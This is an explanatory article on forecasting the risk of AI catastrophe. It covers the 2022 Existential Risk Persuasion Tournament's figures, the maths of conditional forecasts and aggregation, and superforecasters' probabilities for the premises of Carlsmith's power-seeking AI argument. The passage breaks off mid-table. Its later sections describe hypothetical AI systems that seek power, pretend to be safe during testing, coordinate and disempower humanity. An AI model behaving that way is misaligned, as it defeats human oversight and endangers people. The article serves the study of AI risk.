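# Staged and conditional forecasts of AI catastrophe by superforecasters, domain experts and forecasting teams

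## Splitting an AI catastrophe forecast into stages

An AI catastrophe forecast is an estimate of how likely artificial intelligence is to kill a large part of humanity, or to take permanent control of humanity's future, by some date. Well-informed people give estimates that differ by factors of hundreds, and the reasons aren't clear from the numbers alone. Several research projects since 2022 have therefore collected more than one number. In a staged forecast, the forecaster splits the path to catastrophe into stages (powerful AI arrives, it works against human interests, people fail to stop it) and gives each stage a probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened. Some projects also collect estimates of how much a particular event, such as a war between great powers, would change the final forecast.

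Most of the evidence comes from five projects. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) and domain experts worked on long-term threats, including AI. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong results in online competitions, published estimates of AI risk in 2022. In 2023, superforecasters from the company Good Judgment put probabilities on the six premises of philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument that power-seeking AI could permanently disempower humanity. That year FRI also held an "adversarial collaboration" in which 22 people with opposed views of AI risk tried to find out what they disagreed about. In its 2024 conditional-trees study, FRI looked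 for the near-term events that would most change forecasters' minds.

### Conditional probability and the chain rule

The conditional probability P(B|A) is the probability of B on the assumption that A happens. It equals P(A and B) divided by P(A), so that

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A).

Treating "A and B" as a single event and applying the same step again gives the chain rule for three links:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B).

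The stages can depend on one another, but the rule requires each stage's probability to be conditional on all the earlier stages having happened. A forecaster who estimates the third stage without really imagining that the first two have happened will get the wrong overall probability.

Suppose that A is the arrival this century of AI able to do most human work, B is large-scale harm from that AI, and C is the failure of human efforts to stop it. Four imaginary forecasters might answer like this:

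| Forecaster | AI arrives | Large-scale harm, if it arrives | Humans fail to stop it, if both | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 80% | 25% | 50% | 10% |
| Ben | 80% | 25% | 5% | 1% |
| Chloe | 8% | 25% | 50% | 1% |
| Dev | 37% | 12% | 23% | 1% |

The ratio between two people's totals is the product of their ratios at each link. Ada and Ben agree on two links and differ tenfold on the third, so their totals differ tenfold (1 × 1 × 10). Ada's and Dev's totals also differ about tenfold, but the two forecasters differ by a factor of a little over two at every link, so no single argument would settle their disagreement.

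Ben and Chloe give the same total but hold very different views, which a survey that asked only for the total would not show. Ben expects such an AI to be built this century but trusts human defences. Chloe doubts it will be built by then, but if it is, she is as worried as Ada. If such an AI arrived tomorrow, Chloe's forecast would rise to 12.5%, while Ben's would barely change, to 1.25%.

Forecasting tournaments also include conditional questions on ordinary subjects. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of whether North Korea would carry out another nuclear detonation before March 2014 (a) if a United Nations sanctions committee first added names to its list, or (b) if it did not. Only one half of such a question can be scored, because the committee either adds names or doesn't. A higher answer to (a) would not mean that sanctions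 cause tests, since a committee might add names because it expects a test. The same limits apply to AI. For example, a forecast of how humanity would fare against hostile AI can be scored only if hostile AI appears.

### What stages are good for

The most direct use of splitting a forecast into stages is to find where people disagree. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that both sides' views stayed roughly the same after four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament, despite incentives to share good arguments. When a disagreement lasts that long, it helps to know whether the two sides are arguing about the same stage.

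Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, described the adversarial collaboration in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The concerned group put the risk from AI by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptical group put it at about 0.1%. Yet the groups gave similar probabilities, 88% and 90% respectively, to the arrival by 2100 of AI that outperforms people at cognitive work in at least 95% of economically relevant fields. Breaking down the forecast thus shows that they disagree little about whether such systems are possible this century, though Karger allowed that the two groups may picture different things when they read the definition.

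Forecasts of the early stages can also be checked sooner. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) name slow feedback and the lack of good proxies for long-run outcomes as central difficulties of the field. No one can score a forecast of extinction by 2100 until decades from now, and no one would be left to score it if extinction happened. Questions about AI progress in the next few years can be scored once they resolve. FRI has scored 38 of the tournament's near-term questions, all of which resolved by mid-2025.

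It is less clear how much a good score on those questions should count. Ada and Ben agree about the arrival of AI, so a perfect record of forecasting it would not help settle their dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists as an open question whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold systematically different views of long-term existential risk. Questions that resolve by 2030 should allow a first answer.

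### Superforecasters and domain experts

The superforecasters came out of four yearly tournaments sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by the US intelligence community's research arm, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA). Five university teams competed to forecast world events, and the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won each year. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that thousands of the project's volunteers made over a million forecasts on more than 500 events.

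IARPA measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes. The outcome that occurred counts as 1 and the others count as 0. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). Someone who gives 90% to an event that then happens scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If the event doesn't happen, the same forecast scores 1.62.

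After the first year the project picked its 60 best performers, roughly the top 2%, and put them in five teams of twelve. If their results had been due to luck, their scores should have moved back towards the average in the second year. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) found no sign of this. On forecasts from the first week of a question, the superforecasters averaged 0.25 (lower is better), against 0.40 for volunteers with probability training in ordinary teams and 0.46 for untrained volunteers who worked alone. In the last week the scores were 0.07, 0.16 and 0.26. Some of that lead presumably came from working alongside other top performers, not just from individual talent. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports some decline over the tournament as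 a whole, with about 70% of superforecasters keeping their status from one year to the next, still far more than luck would produce. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, still awards the title.

The forecasters have a real track record on short-range questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by April or whether Moody's would downgrade Greek debt by the end of November. In the tournament's first two years, questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. Kokotajlo notes that geopolitical events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead and much less so at five, ten or twenty, and that the tournament data therefore have no direct bearing on long-range questions about AI. He also thinks the skills seem general, since people who did well on some topics tended to do well on others.

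Besides distance in time, a second problem is that the probabilities in dispute are so low. Kokotajlo writes that IARPA chose questions whose sensible answers would fall between 10% and 90%, whereas the disagreement over AI extinction is largely about probabilities below that range. If two forecasters give 1% and 0.1% to an event that does not happen, their Brier scores are 0.0002 and 0.000002, a difference too small to notice in a season's average. Mellers and colleagues found that rounding superforecasters' answers to the nearest 10% made them less accurate, evidence that they could distinguish about a dozen levels of likelihood. That result is impressive for geopolitics, but it does not show that anyone can tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance. Karger conceded to Rodriguez and Harris that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

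Organisers choose domain experts for these studies because of their work on AI or existential risk, without requiring a forecasting record. This may create a selection effect, because people who already fear AI are more likely to spend a career on its dangers. Karger left open whether the experts' forecasts differ from the superforecasters' because the experts overrate the risk or because the superforecasters know too little about the subject. For the adversarial collaboration, FRI deliberately brought together people from the two extremes, so its group figures do not represent expert opinion as a whole.

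Research has not yet shown whether top forecasters or domain experts are more reliable. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a 2022 literature review by the forum writers technicalities and Misha_Yagudin and the research consultancy Arb, found surprisingly few direct comparisons. In the best of them, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. The review also disputes a popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information by 30%. The study behind that claim tested the Good Judgment Project's best method of combining forecasts, which drew on ordinary volunteers as well as superforecasters. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment replied that most of the research in the review did not include superforecasters, a fair objection that weakens the case for either side. The reviewers suspected that expertise might help in forecasting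 machine learning, and gave this a 40% probability.

### Extinction, catastrophe, disempowerment and existential catastrophe

A probability of "AI doom" means little without a definition of doom. The 2022 tournament defined extinction as a fall in world population below 5,000, so not everyone had to die, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out. It defined catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. An event that killed 99.9% of today's eight billion people would leave eight million survivors, so it would count as a catastrophe but not as extinction. The Black Death killed about a fifth of the world's people but might not meet the tournament's definition of catastrophe, because it took decades.

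Disempowerment means that nearly all humans permanently lose power to AI systems. It need not involve any deaths, so a forecaster can, without contradiction, think it more likely than either of the tournament's outcomes.

An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other drastic, permanent loss of humanity's potential. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review article, lists irrecoverable collapse and certain dystopias alongside extinction. The term normally includes disempowerment, but it excludes disasters from which civilisation recovers, even if they kill a billion people.

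These choices affect how much forecasters disagree as well as how high the estimated risk is. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that, for all causes together, the tournament's experts were about six times as worried as its superforecasters about extinction by 2100, but only about twice as worried about catastrophe. Two studies may therefore report different gaps between experts and superforecasters because they used different outcomes.

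### Turning many forecasts into one

A group's forecast also depends on the method used to combine its members' answers. The median is the middle answer, and the mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number. The geometric mean of odds is calculated by converting each probability to odds (the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 10% becomes 1/9), multiplying the odds of all *n* forecasters, and taking the *n*th root. The result is then converted back to a probability. For forecasts of 1%, 10% and 50%, the pooled odds are the cube root of 1/99 × 1/9 × 1, or about 0.104, which is a probability of about 9%.

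| Three forecasts | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 50% | 10% | 20.3% | 9.4% |
| 0.01%, 10%, 50% | 10% | 20.0% | 2.2% |
| 1%, 10%, 90% | 10% | 33.7% | 17.8% |

When the lowest forecast drops from 1% to 0.01%, the mean barely changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls by three quarters. The median stays the same when the lowest or highest forecast becomes more extreme.

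The Good Judgment Project had its best results with a version of the geometric mean of odds. Mellers and colleagues explain that the project gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, then raised the result to a power estimated from the data. A power above 1 pushes the group's answer towards 0% or 100%, on the reasoning that each member has only part of the evidence and is too timid alone. This can change forecasts of rare events a lot. With a power of 2, the 9.4% in the first row becomes about 1.1%. The project had hundreds of resolved questions from which to estimate the power, but there are none for human extinction.

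There is also a reasonable case for the plain mean. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers an outsider who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and has no idea which to trust. If one of them is right, and each is equally likely to be the one, the outsider's probability should be the mean, 5.5%. The geometric mean of odds would give 3.2%. The better method therefore depends on whether the forecasters have different pieces of evidence or competing models of the world, and forecasters of AI risk probably differ in both ways. The tournament's headline figures are medians, which keep a few extreme answers from swinging the result, but a worried minority could move from 20% to 90% without changing the published number.

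## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Before the tournament, published probabilities of human extinction came mostly from single authors or quick polls. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord published one widely cited set in *The Precipice* (2020), which put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2120 at 10%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he and Tetlock could find no systematic survey of a large group's views on such risks, and that they applied for a grant in 2021 to run one.

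FRI asked participants how likely two AI disasters of different severity were by each of three dates. In a later survey, it also asked how likely extinction would be if artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any work a person can) arrived by 2070. FRI did not ask about every stage leading to a disaster, but the answers are enough to identify part of the disagreement.

### Rounds, teams and rewards

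The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. A post on the AI results by FRI and Rose Hadshar swaps these figures, but this must be a slip, because its own table has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions. The experts came from several fields, including AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats, and only about 30 were AI experts.

Karger described four rounds:

1. Each person forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
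2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts from all fields joined teams of experts, and both revised their forecasts.
3. FRI merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more.

All participants answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions on subjects such as AI spending and the state of democracy. They also had to explain their forecasts in every round, and wrote more than five million words. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and FRI paid cash prizes to the winners.

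Paying for accuracy was harder. For dates after 2030, FRI used reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and the experts would say. For example, a superforecaster might think human extinction from AI by 2100 has a probability of 0.1%, but expect other superforecasters to say 0.4% and experts to say 3%. Her score depends on how close the 0.4% and 3% are to those groups' actual forecasts, not on her own 0.1%.

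Reciprocal scoring is used in the hope that someone who can predict other careful people's forecasts has understood the arguments, and so probably has good judgement on the question itself. Hadshar cites some evidence that people who are good at predicting others' forecasts also forecast events well over short periods, but nobody knows whether that holds over decades. The method also can't detect a mistake that everyone shares.

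### The AI forecasts

These are the median forecasts at the end of the tournament, with the AI experts' figure divided by the superforecasters' in the last column.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 6.8 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
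| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |

These figures are easy to confuse with the tournament's forecasts for all causes combined. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median forecast of extinction by 2100 from any cause as 6% among experts of every kind and 1% among superforecasters. At one point in his interview, Karger himself gave 6% and 1% as the forecasts for AI.

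The ratio of the AI experts' forecasts to the superforecasters' shrinks at later dates because the superforecasters place a larger share of the risk after 2050. Their median for AI extinction by 2050 is about 8% of their median for 2100, compared with 37% for the AI experts.

The experts put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid impact, at 0.004%, and the superforecasters gave almost exactly the same figure. Karger takes this as a sign that experts aren't simply bad at handling small probabilities, since the two groups agreed where there was a long historical record to work from. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar observation about natural plagues and global warming.

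The superforecasters considered AI risk important despite their low forecasts. When FRI asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The one exception was a question about dividing $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these risks. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk and the second most to AI.

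Self-selection may have affected both medians. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. AI risk is a prominent concern in that movement, so this probably raised the experts' estimates. But Karger suggested that the most worried experts may have felt they had no time for a long forecasting exercise, and three superforecasters told him they were not taking part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. If more of these people had participated, the gap between the two groups' medians might have been even wider.

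### From catastrophe to extinction

The two outcomes contain a hidden stage. Nobody asked how likely extinction would be once AI had killed more than a tenth of humanity, but for any single forecaster the answer follows from the two numbers. Extinction by 2100 cannot happen without a catastrophe on the way, because a population that never lost more than 10% of its members in five years would need over 600 years to shrink from eight billion to 5,000. So

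P(extinction | catastrophe) = P(extinction) ÷ P(catastrophe).

With the medians for 2100, this gives 0.38 ÷ 2.13, or about 18%, for the superforecasters and 3 ÷ 12, or 25%, for the AI experts. The eightfold gap on extinction is therefore a 5.6-fold gap on catastrophe multiplied by a 1.4-fold gap on the chance that a catastrophe leads to extinction. The groups disagree mainly about whether AI will kill some 800 million people, and much less about whether a disaster of that size would lead to extinction.

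It is a little surprising that the superforecasters' figure is as high as 18%. They thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe (4% against 2.13%), but put nuclear extinction at only 0.074%. Dividing the probability of extinction by the probability of catastrophe gives under 2% for nuclear war and a little over 1% for engineered pathogens. Their forecasts imply that an AI catastrophe is about ten times as likely as a nuclear one to end in extinction. Astral Codex Ten suggests this may be because AI could deliberately hunt down survivors.

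The catastrophe forecast still combines several events: powerful AI arrives, it turns against people or malicious people gain control of it, and attempts to contain it fail.

Dividing medians can also mislead, because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the other. Suppose three people put catastrophe at 1%, 2% and 10%, and extinction at 0.9%, 0.02% and 0.1%. The median for extinction is 0.1% and the median for catastrophe is 2%, which gives a ratio of 5%. But the three people's own conditional probabilities are 90%, 1% and 1%, none of which is close to 5%. Individual answers would show which group's conditional probability is higher, but with medians alone, 18% and 25% are too close to be sure.

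The result also depends on the date. By 2050, the ratio of extinction risk to catastrophe risk is about 4% in the superforecasters' forecasts and 22% in the AI experts'. This roughly fivefold gap is almost as large as the gap between their forecasts of catastrophe itself. Timing may explain some of it, because a disaster that began in 2048 would have only two years to cause extinction by 2050, and the superforecasters may expect disasters to come later or unfold more slowly. The superforecasters' ratio also depends on their 0.03% forecast of extinction, and nobody has shown that people can forecast well at probabilities that low.

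### Extinction if AGI arrives by 2070

The tournament had no conditional question about human extinction from AI, but FRI asked one in the survey afterwards, which 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts answered. They were asked to "assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arisen by 2070" and give the probability of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200. AGI meant any scenario in which cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour, or in which AI changed the world just as profoundly. A second version replaced AGI with transformative AI (TAI), which meant a year in which the world's real economic output was more than 15% above its previous record.

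| Probability of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| By 2100, if TAI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| By 2200, if TAI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

The first row differs from the headline medians because it shows the tournament forecasts of the people who answered the survey. FRI's full report, as quoted by Astral Codex Ten, compares the 1% with the 0.38% given by all the superforecasters, a 2.6-fold increase. A fairer comparison is with the respondents' own 0.225%, which makes the increase more than fourfold. The experts' median tripled.

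Assuming AGI narrows the gap between the groups from about ninefold to sixfold. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to be about what happens after AGI arrives, since the gap should have narrowed much more if the superforecasters' forecasts were low mainly because they doubted AGI would arrive by 2070. The TAI version supports this less strongly, because the gap there falls to threefold. The difference between the versions comes entirely from the experts, whose median halves when the definition changes, and with 23 people a few answers could have caused that. The groups are also closer in their forecasts for 2200, because the superforecasters' figure triples between 2100 and 2200 while the experts' hardly rises. Part of the dispute is therefore about how long after AGI the danger would last.

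The wording of the survey question is ambiguous. The tournament question was about extinction caused by AI, but the survey question referred only to "human extinction", which, read literally, covers every cause. The answers of 1% and 6% match the tournament's medians for extinction from any cause, so on the literal reading AGI would add nothing to the danger. FRI treats the answers as forecasts of AI extinction, and most people who had just spent months on the tournament probably read the question that way, but some may not have.

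The numbers are also hard to reconcile. If they all refer to AI extinction, then by the chain rule the probability of AGI by 2070 multiplied by the conditional 1% can't exceed the superforecasters' overall 0.225%, so the probability of AGI by 2070 can be at most 22.5%. Yet their median date for advanced AI in the tournament was 2060, which suggests a better than even chance by 2070. One possible reason is that the tournament defined advanced AI by a list of capabilities, which may be easier to satisfy than replacing all human labour. Comparing medians may also account for some of the mismatch, and many people may have answered the conditional question without checking it against their earlier forecasts.

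### Differences within the groups

Some of the disagreement within each group shows up when FRI separates out the people who were best at predicting others' forecasts.

| Median for 2100 | AI catastrophe | AI extinction |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Best-scoring fifth of superforecasters (16 people) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Best-scoring fifth of AI experts (5 people) | 3% | 0.24% |

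The best-scoring AI experts gave extinction less than one-twelfth the probability that AI experts in general did, a larger difference than the one between AI experts and superforecasters. Their estimate was also lower than the typical superforecaster's. Dividing the probability of extinction by the probability of catastrophe gives the implied chance that a catastrophe would lead to extinction. This is only 8% for these experts and 5% for the best-scoring superforecasters, so it varies considerably depending on whose forecasts are used.

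If skill at predicting others is a sign of good judgement, this is a reason to prefer the lower forecasts. But five people are very few, and Hadshar points out that superforecasters did better overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together, so their advantage may come from knowing each other's opinions rather than from better judgement.

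Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated how worried other people were. This would lower their scores whether or not they were right about AI. People tend to assume that others think as they do, which lowers scores more for those with unusual views.

The same paper reports that these participants gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when their forecasts can't soon be proved wrong. That is plausible, but a more charitable explanation is that someone can expect AI progress over two years to look ordinary and still fear what AI will do by 2100. When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, their medians were far apart on hardly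 any short-run questions. FRI has since found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, so the results so far do not favour either explanation.

Participants who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. Some of the disagreement about AI may therefore have little to do with AI itself. Karger suggests that it may reflect general beliefs about how fragile the world is or how well governments respond to danger.

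Another possibility is that people differ in how they use small numbers. FRI also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median probability of AI extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' median and the experts'. When FRI showed the same people the probabilities of eight or ten rare events and asked again, their median fell to one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. In a later version, FRI removed the rarest events from the list, and several people chose the lowest number still on it. They may have used that number just to mean "very unlikely."

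At the time of the interview, FRI had not repeated this test with superforecasters or experts. The effect would probably be much smaller for them, because they have more practice with probabilities or had already thought about the subject. But even a small fraction of the effect would matter when the forecasts in dispute are 0.38% and 3%.

### Why so few people changed their minds

In the first round, before any discussion, the superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.5% and the AI experts' was 6%. By the end, these had fallen to 0.38% and 3%. The gap narrowed from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, with nearly all the change coming from the experts. Their median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times in the first round.

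Karger advised against reading much into the change. It is statistically significant only if the forecasts are independent of one another, which is doubtful for people who had been arguing in teams. News about AI safety during those months could also have reassured the experts. According to a commenter on FRI's announcement, 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out of the tournament. If the more worried experts were more likely to leave, the median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

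In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, FRI asked a few participants whether they wanted to revise their forecasts. Astral Codex Ten reports that most did not.

Several participants blamed the debate itself. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote in an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten that the effort at persuasion was "spread too thinly over 59 questions". The organisers asked everyone to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to answer more. McCluskey would rather have spent the time on a few central questions, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Many of the superforecasters he argued with suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely at his reasons for disagreeing.

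He also did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, although he met only a small fraction of the participants. FRI chose its experts by publication record and work history, and someone can publish on the dangers of AI without having built an AI system.

Other participants described similar problems in comments on FRI's announcement. One spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics. Feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then this participant's memory of the details had faded. The participant had a dozen teammates, mostly identified by anonymous usernames, and many of their notes seemed hastily written. Another participant doubted that comment threads were suited to such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls.

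Karger, who followed the discussions as they happened, gave a more mixed account. Some exchanges were unproductive. An expert would base a forecast on Ord's book, a superforecaster would reply that this was just one philosopher's opinion, and both would repeat themselves. In others, someone pointed out a fact that a teammate had overlooked, and the teammate revised the forecast. Karger accepted many criticisms of the format, including that participants never had to meet, even by video, and that nobody guided them towards their disagreements.

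He did not accept that better debate would have produced agreement. In the adversarial collaboration the following year, participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on AI risk alone and, in his view, largely understood each other's arguments by the end, but they still converged very little. This is good evidence that shallow debate was not the main obstacle, though people with such strongly opposed views may be unusually hard to persuade. A longer discussion of fewer questions might still have moved some of the less committed participants in 2022.

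## Superforecasters on the six premises of the power-seeking AI argument

Good Judgment asked superforecasters for a separate probability for each step that the tournament's catastrophe forecasts had combined. It took the steps from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report Joe Carlsmith wrote as a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation.

### Carlsmith's premises and figures

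The argument is about "APS" systems, which are advanced, planning and strategically aware. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, and it understands the world well enough to see what it could gain from having power over people. It need not be good at everything, so the definition is easier to meet than most definitions of AGI.

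The six premises all concern the period up to 2070, and each one after the first assumes that the earlier ones are true:

1. Timelines: it becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they meet in use, than to build ones that would but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
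4. High-impact failures: some deployed APS systems do seek power in unintended ways, because of problems with their objectives, and together do more than $1 trillion of damage (in 2021 dollars).
5. Disempowerment: this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe: that loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith uses "incentives" broadly. If customers want tables and carpenters can make only flammable ones, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even though nobody wants a fire. The third premise compares the difficulty of building aligned systems with that of building misaligned ones that people would still want to deploy, so it could be false even if alignment were hard, as long as unsafe systems were easy to spot and nobody wanted to deploy them. The fourth premise's threshold of a trillion dollars in damage is about six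 times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, somewhat more than the cost of Chernobyl, and a sixteenth of one estimate of what Covid-19 cost the United States.

Carlsmith gave a probability and a short reason for each premise. His 65% for timelines came from his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on his colleagues' research and expert opinion. He gave incentives 80% because planning and strategic awareness seem useful for many tasks, and left 20% for the possibility that collections of specialised systems would do those tasks instead. He gave alignment difficulty 40%. He expected a perfectly safe system to be very hard to build, but thought testing would reveal many problems before deployment, and was unsure how often a system would successfully pretend to be safe.

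He put high-impact failures at 65%, since by that point people are building dangerous systems that are tempting to use, and the least careful companies or governments will probably use them. Early accidents might still prompt a response in time. Disempowerment got 40%, because there is a big difference between a trillion dollars of damage and the defeat of humanity, though a world that had let things go so far would be in a bad position. He gave catastrophe 95% and admitted that he had not thought about it much. The product is

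0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for disasters that do not fit the premises, such as one caused by power-seeking systems that fall short of the APS definition. He also tried low and high values for every premise, which gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and said his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, but he did not publish new figures for the individual premises, so only his original 5% estimate can be compared with the superforecasters' premise by premise.

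### How Good Judgment collected the forecasts

Open Philanthropy paid for the project through a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had first proposed it in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took it over when FTX collapsed. Open Philanthropy also employed the author, which is less worrying because the results did not agree with him.

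Twenty-one superforecasters, ten with expertise in AI and eleven without, read Carlsmith's report. Working alone, each wrote a review and gave a probability for each premise. Good Judgment collected these in September 2022. It then put the questions on a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another as a team, and other superforecasters added forecasts. In May 2023 it reopened the questions for a last update. The final figures are the medians of everyone's most recent forecasts.

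| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters alone, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 | Carlsmith's figure ÷ May 2023 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% | 0.8 |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% | 0.9 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% | 0.7 |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% | 2.6 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% | 8 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% | 2.4 |
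| Product of the six figures | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 25 |
| Overall forecast | 5% | 0.3% | 1% | 5 |

The superforecasters gave an overall forecast as well as the six conditional ones. The median overall forecast was a third of the product of the six conditional medians in 2022 and about five times the product in 2023.

Between the two rounds, the medians rose for the first three premises and fell for the last three. The second group included new members, and OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the rounds, so the medians alone don't show how much of the change came from the team discussion.

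### Where the superforecasters and Carlsmith disagree

Carlsmith's probabilities for the six premises multiply to a figure 25 times as high as the superforecasters' final medians do. The whole gap comes from the last three premises. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three, which cover timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty. Their medians imply a 42% chance, compared with his 21%, that by 2070 the world will be able to build APS systems, will have strong reasons to do so, and will find safe ones much harder to make than tempting unsafe ones.

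Taken together, the first four premises give about a 10% chance of a trillion dollars of damage on the superforecasters' medians, close to the 13.5% on Carlsmith's figures. That would be the costliest technological accident in history, and 10% is a high forecast for people often described as dismissive of AI risk.

Most of the gap comes from the disempowerment premise. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that power-seeking on this scale would go on to disempower humanity, while the superforecasters gave 5%. If they had accepted his 40% and kept all their other answers, the 25-fold gap would have shrunk to about threefold. Their reasons for the lower estimate concern how well people would resist and whether AI systems would work together.

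The exact ratios at the fourth and fifth premises depend partly on Carlsmith's $1 trillion threshold for a high-impact failure. With a threshold of $100 trillion, fewer failures would count as high-impact, but a larger share of those that did would end in disempowerment. The product of the two probabilities would not change with the threshold if everyone's answers were consistent. If APS systems are tempting to deploy and hard to make safe, Carlsmith's figures give a 26% chance that they disempower humanity (0.65 × 0.40), and the superforecasters' medians give 1.25% (0.25 × 0.05), a 21-fold difference.

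Unlike the estimates for the other premises, the 40% for the last one mixes prediction with moral judgement. Someone could agree with Carlsmith about everything that will happen and still deny that it would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith mentions that the AI systems in charge might have good values, or good lives of their own. He cares whether people choose to share power with AI or have it forced on them, but a forecaster might not. Skill at forecasting elections or wars doesn't give anyone special authority on the moral part.

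The group's forecasts also probably shifted less than the fall in this median from 76.5% to 40% suggests. In the first round, eleven of the superforecasters gave 75% or more, eight gave 20% or less, and two were in between. When a group is split like that, a few new members or changed answers can move the median a lot.

### The expert reviewers

Carlsmith is one person, so his disagreement with the superforecasters could reflect only his own views. Open Philanthropy had also asked specialists to review the report and answer nearly the same survey. Twelve of these reviews are public. The reviewers include philosophers, AI safety researchers, a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist. The table below shows their medians next to the first-round medians of the superforecasters with and without AI expertise. A few answers were missing or ambiguous, so the figures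 are approximate.

| Premise | Expert reviewers | Superforecasters with AI expertise | Superforecasters without AI expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 70% | 75% | 60% |
| Incentives | 80% | 89.5% | 82% |
| Alignment difficulty | 57.5% | 65% | 40% |
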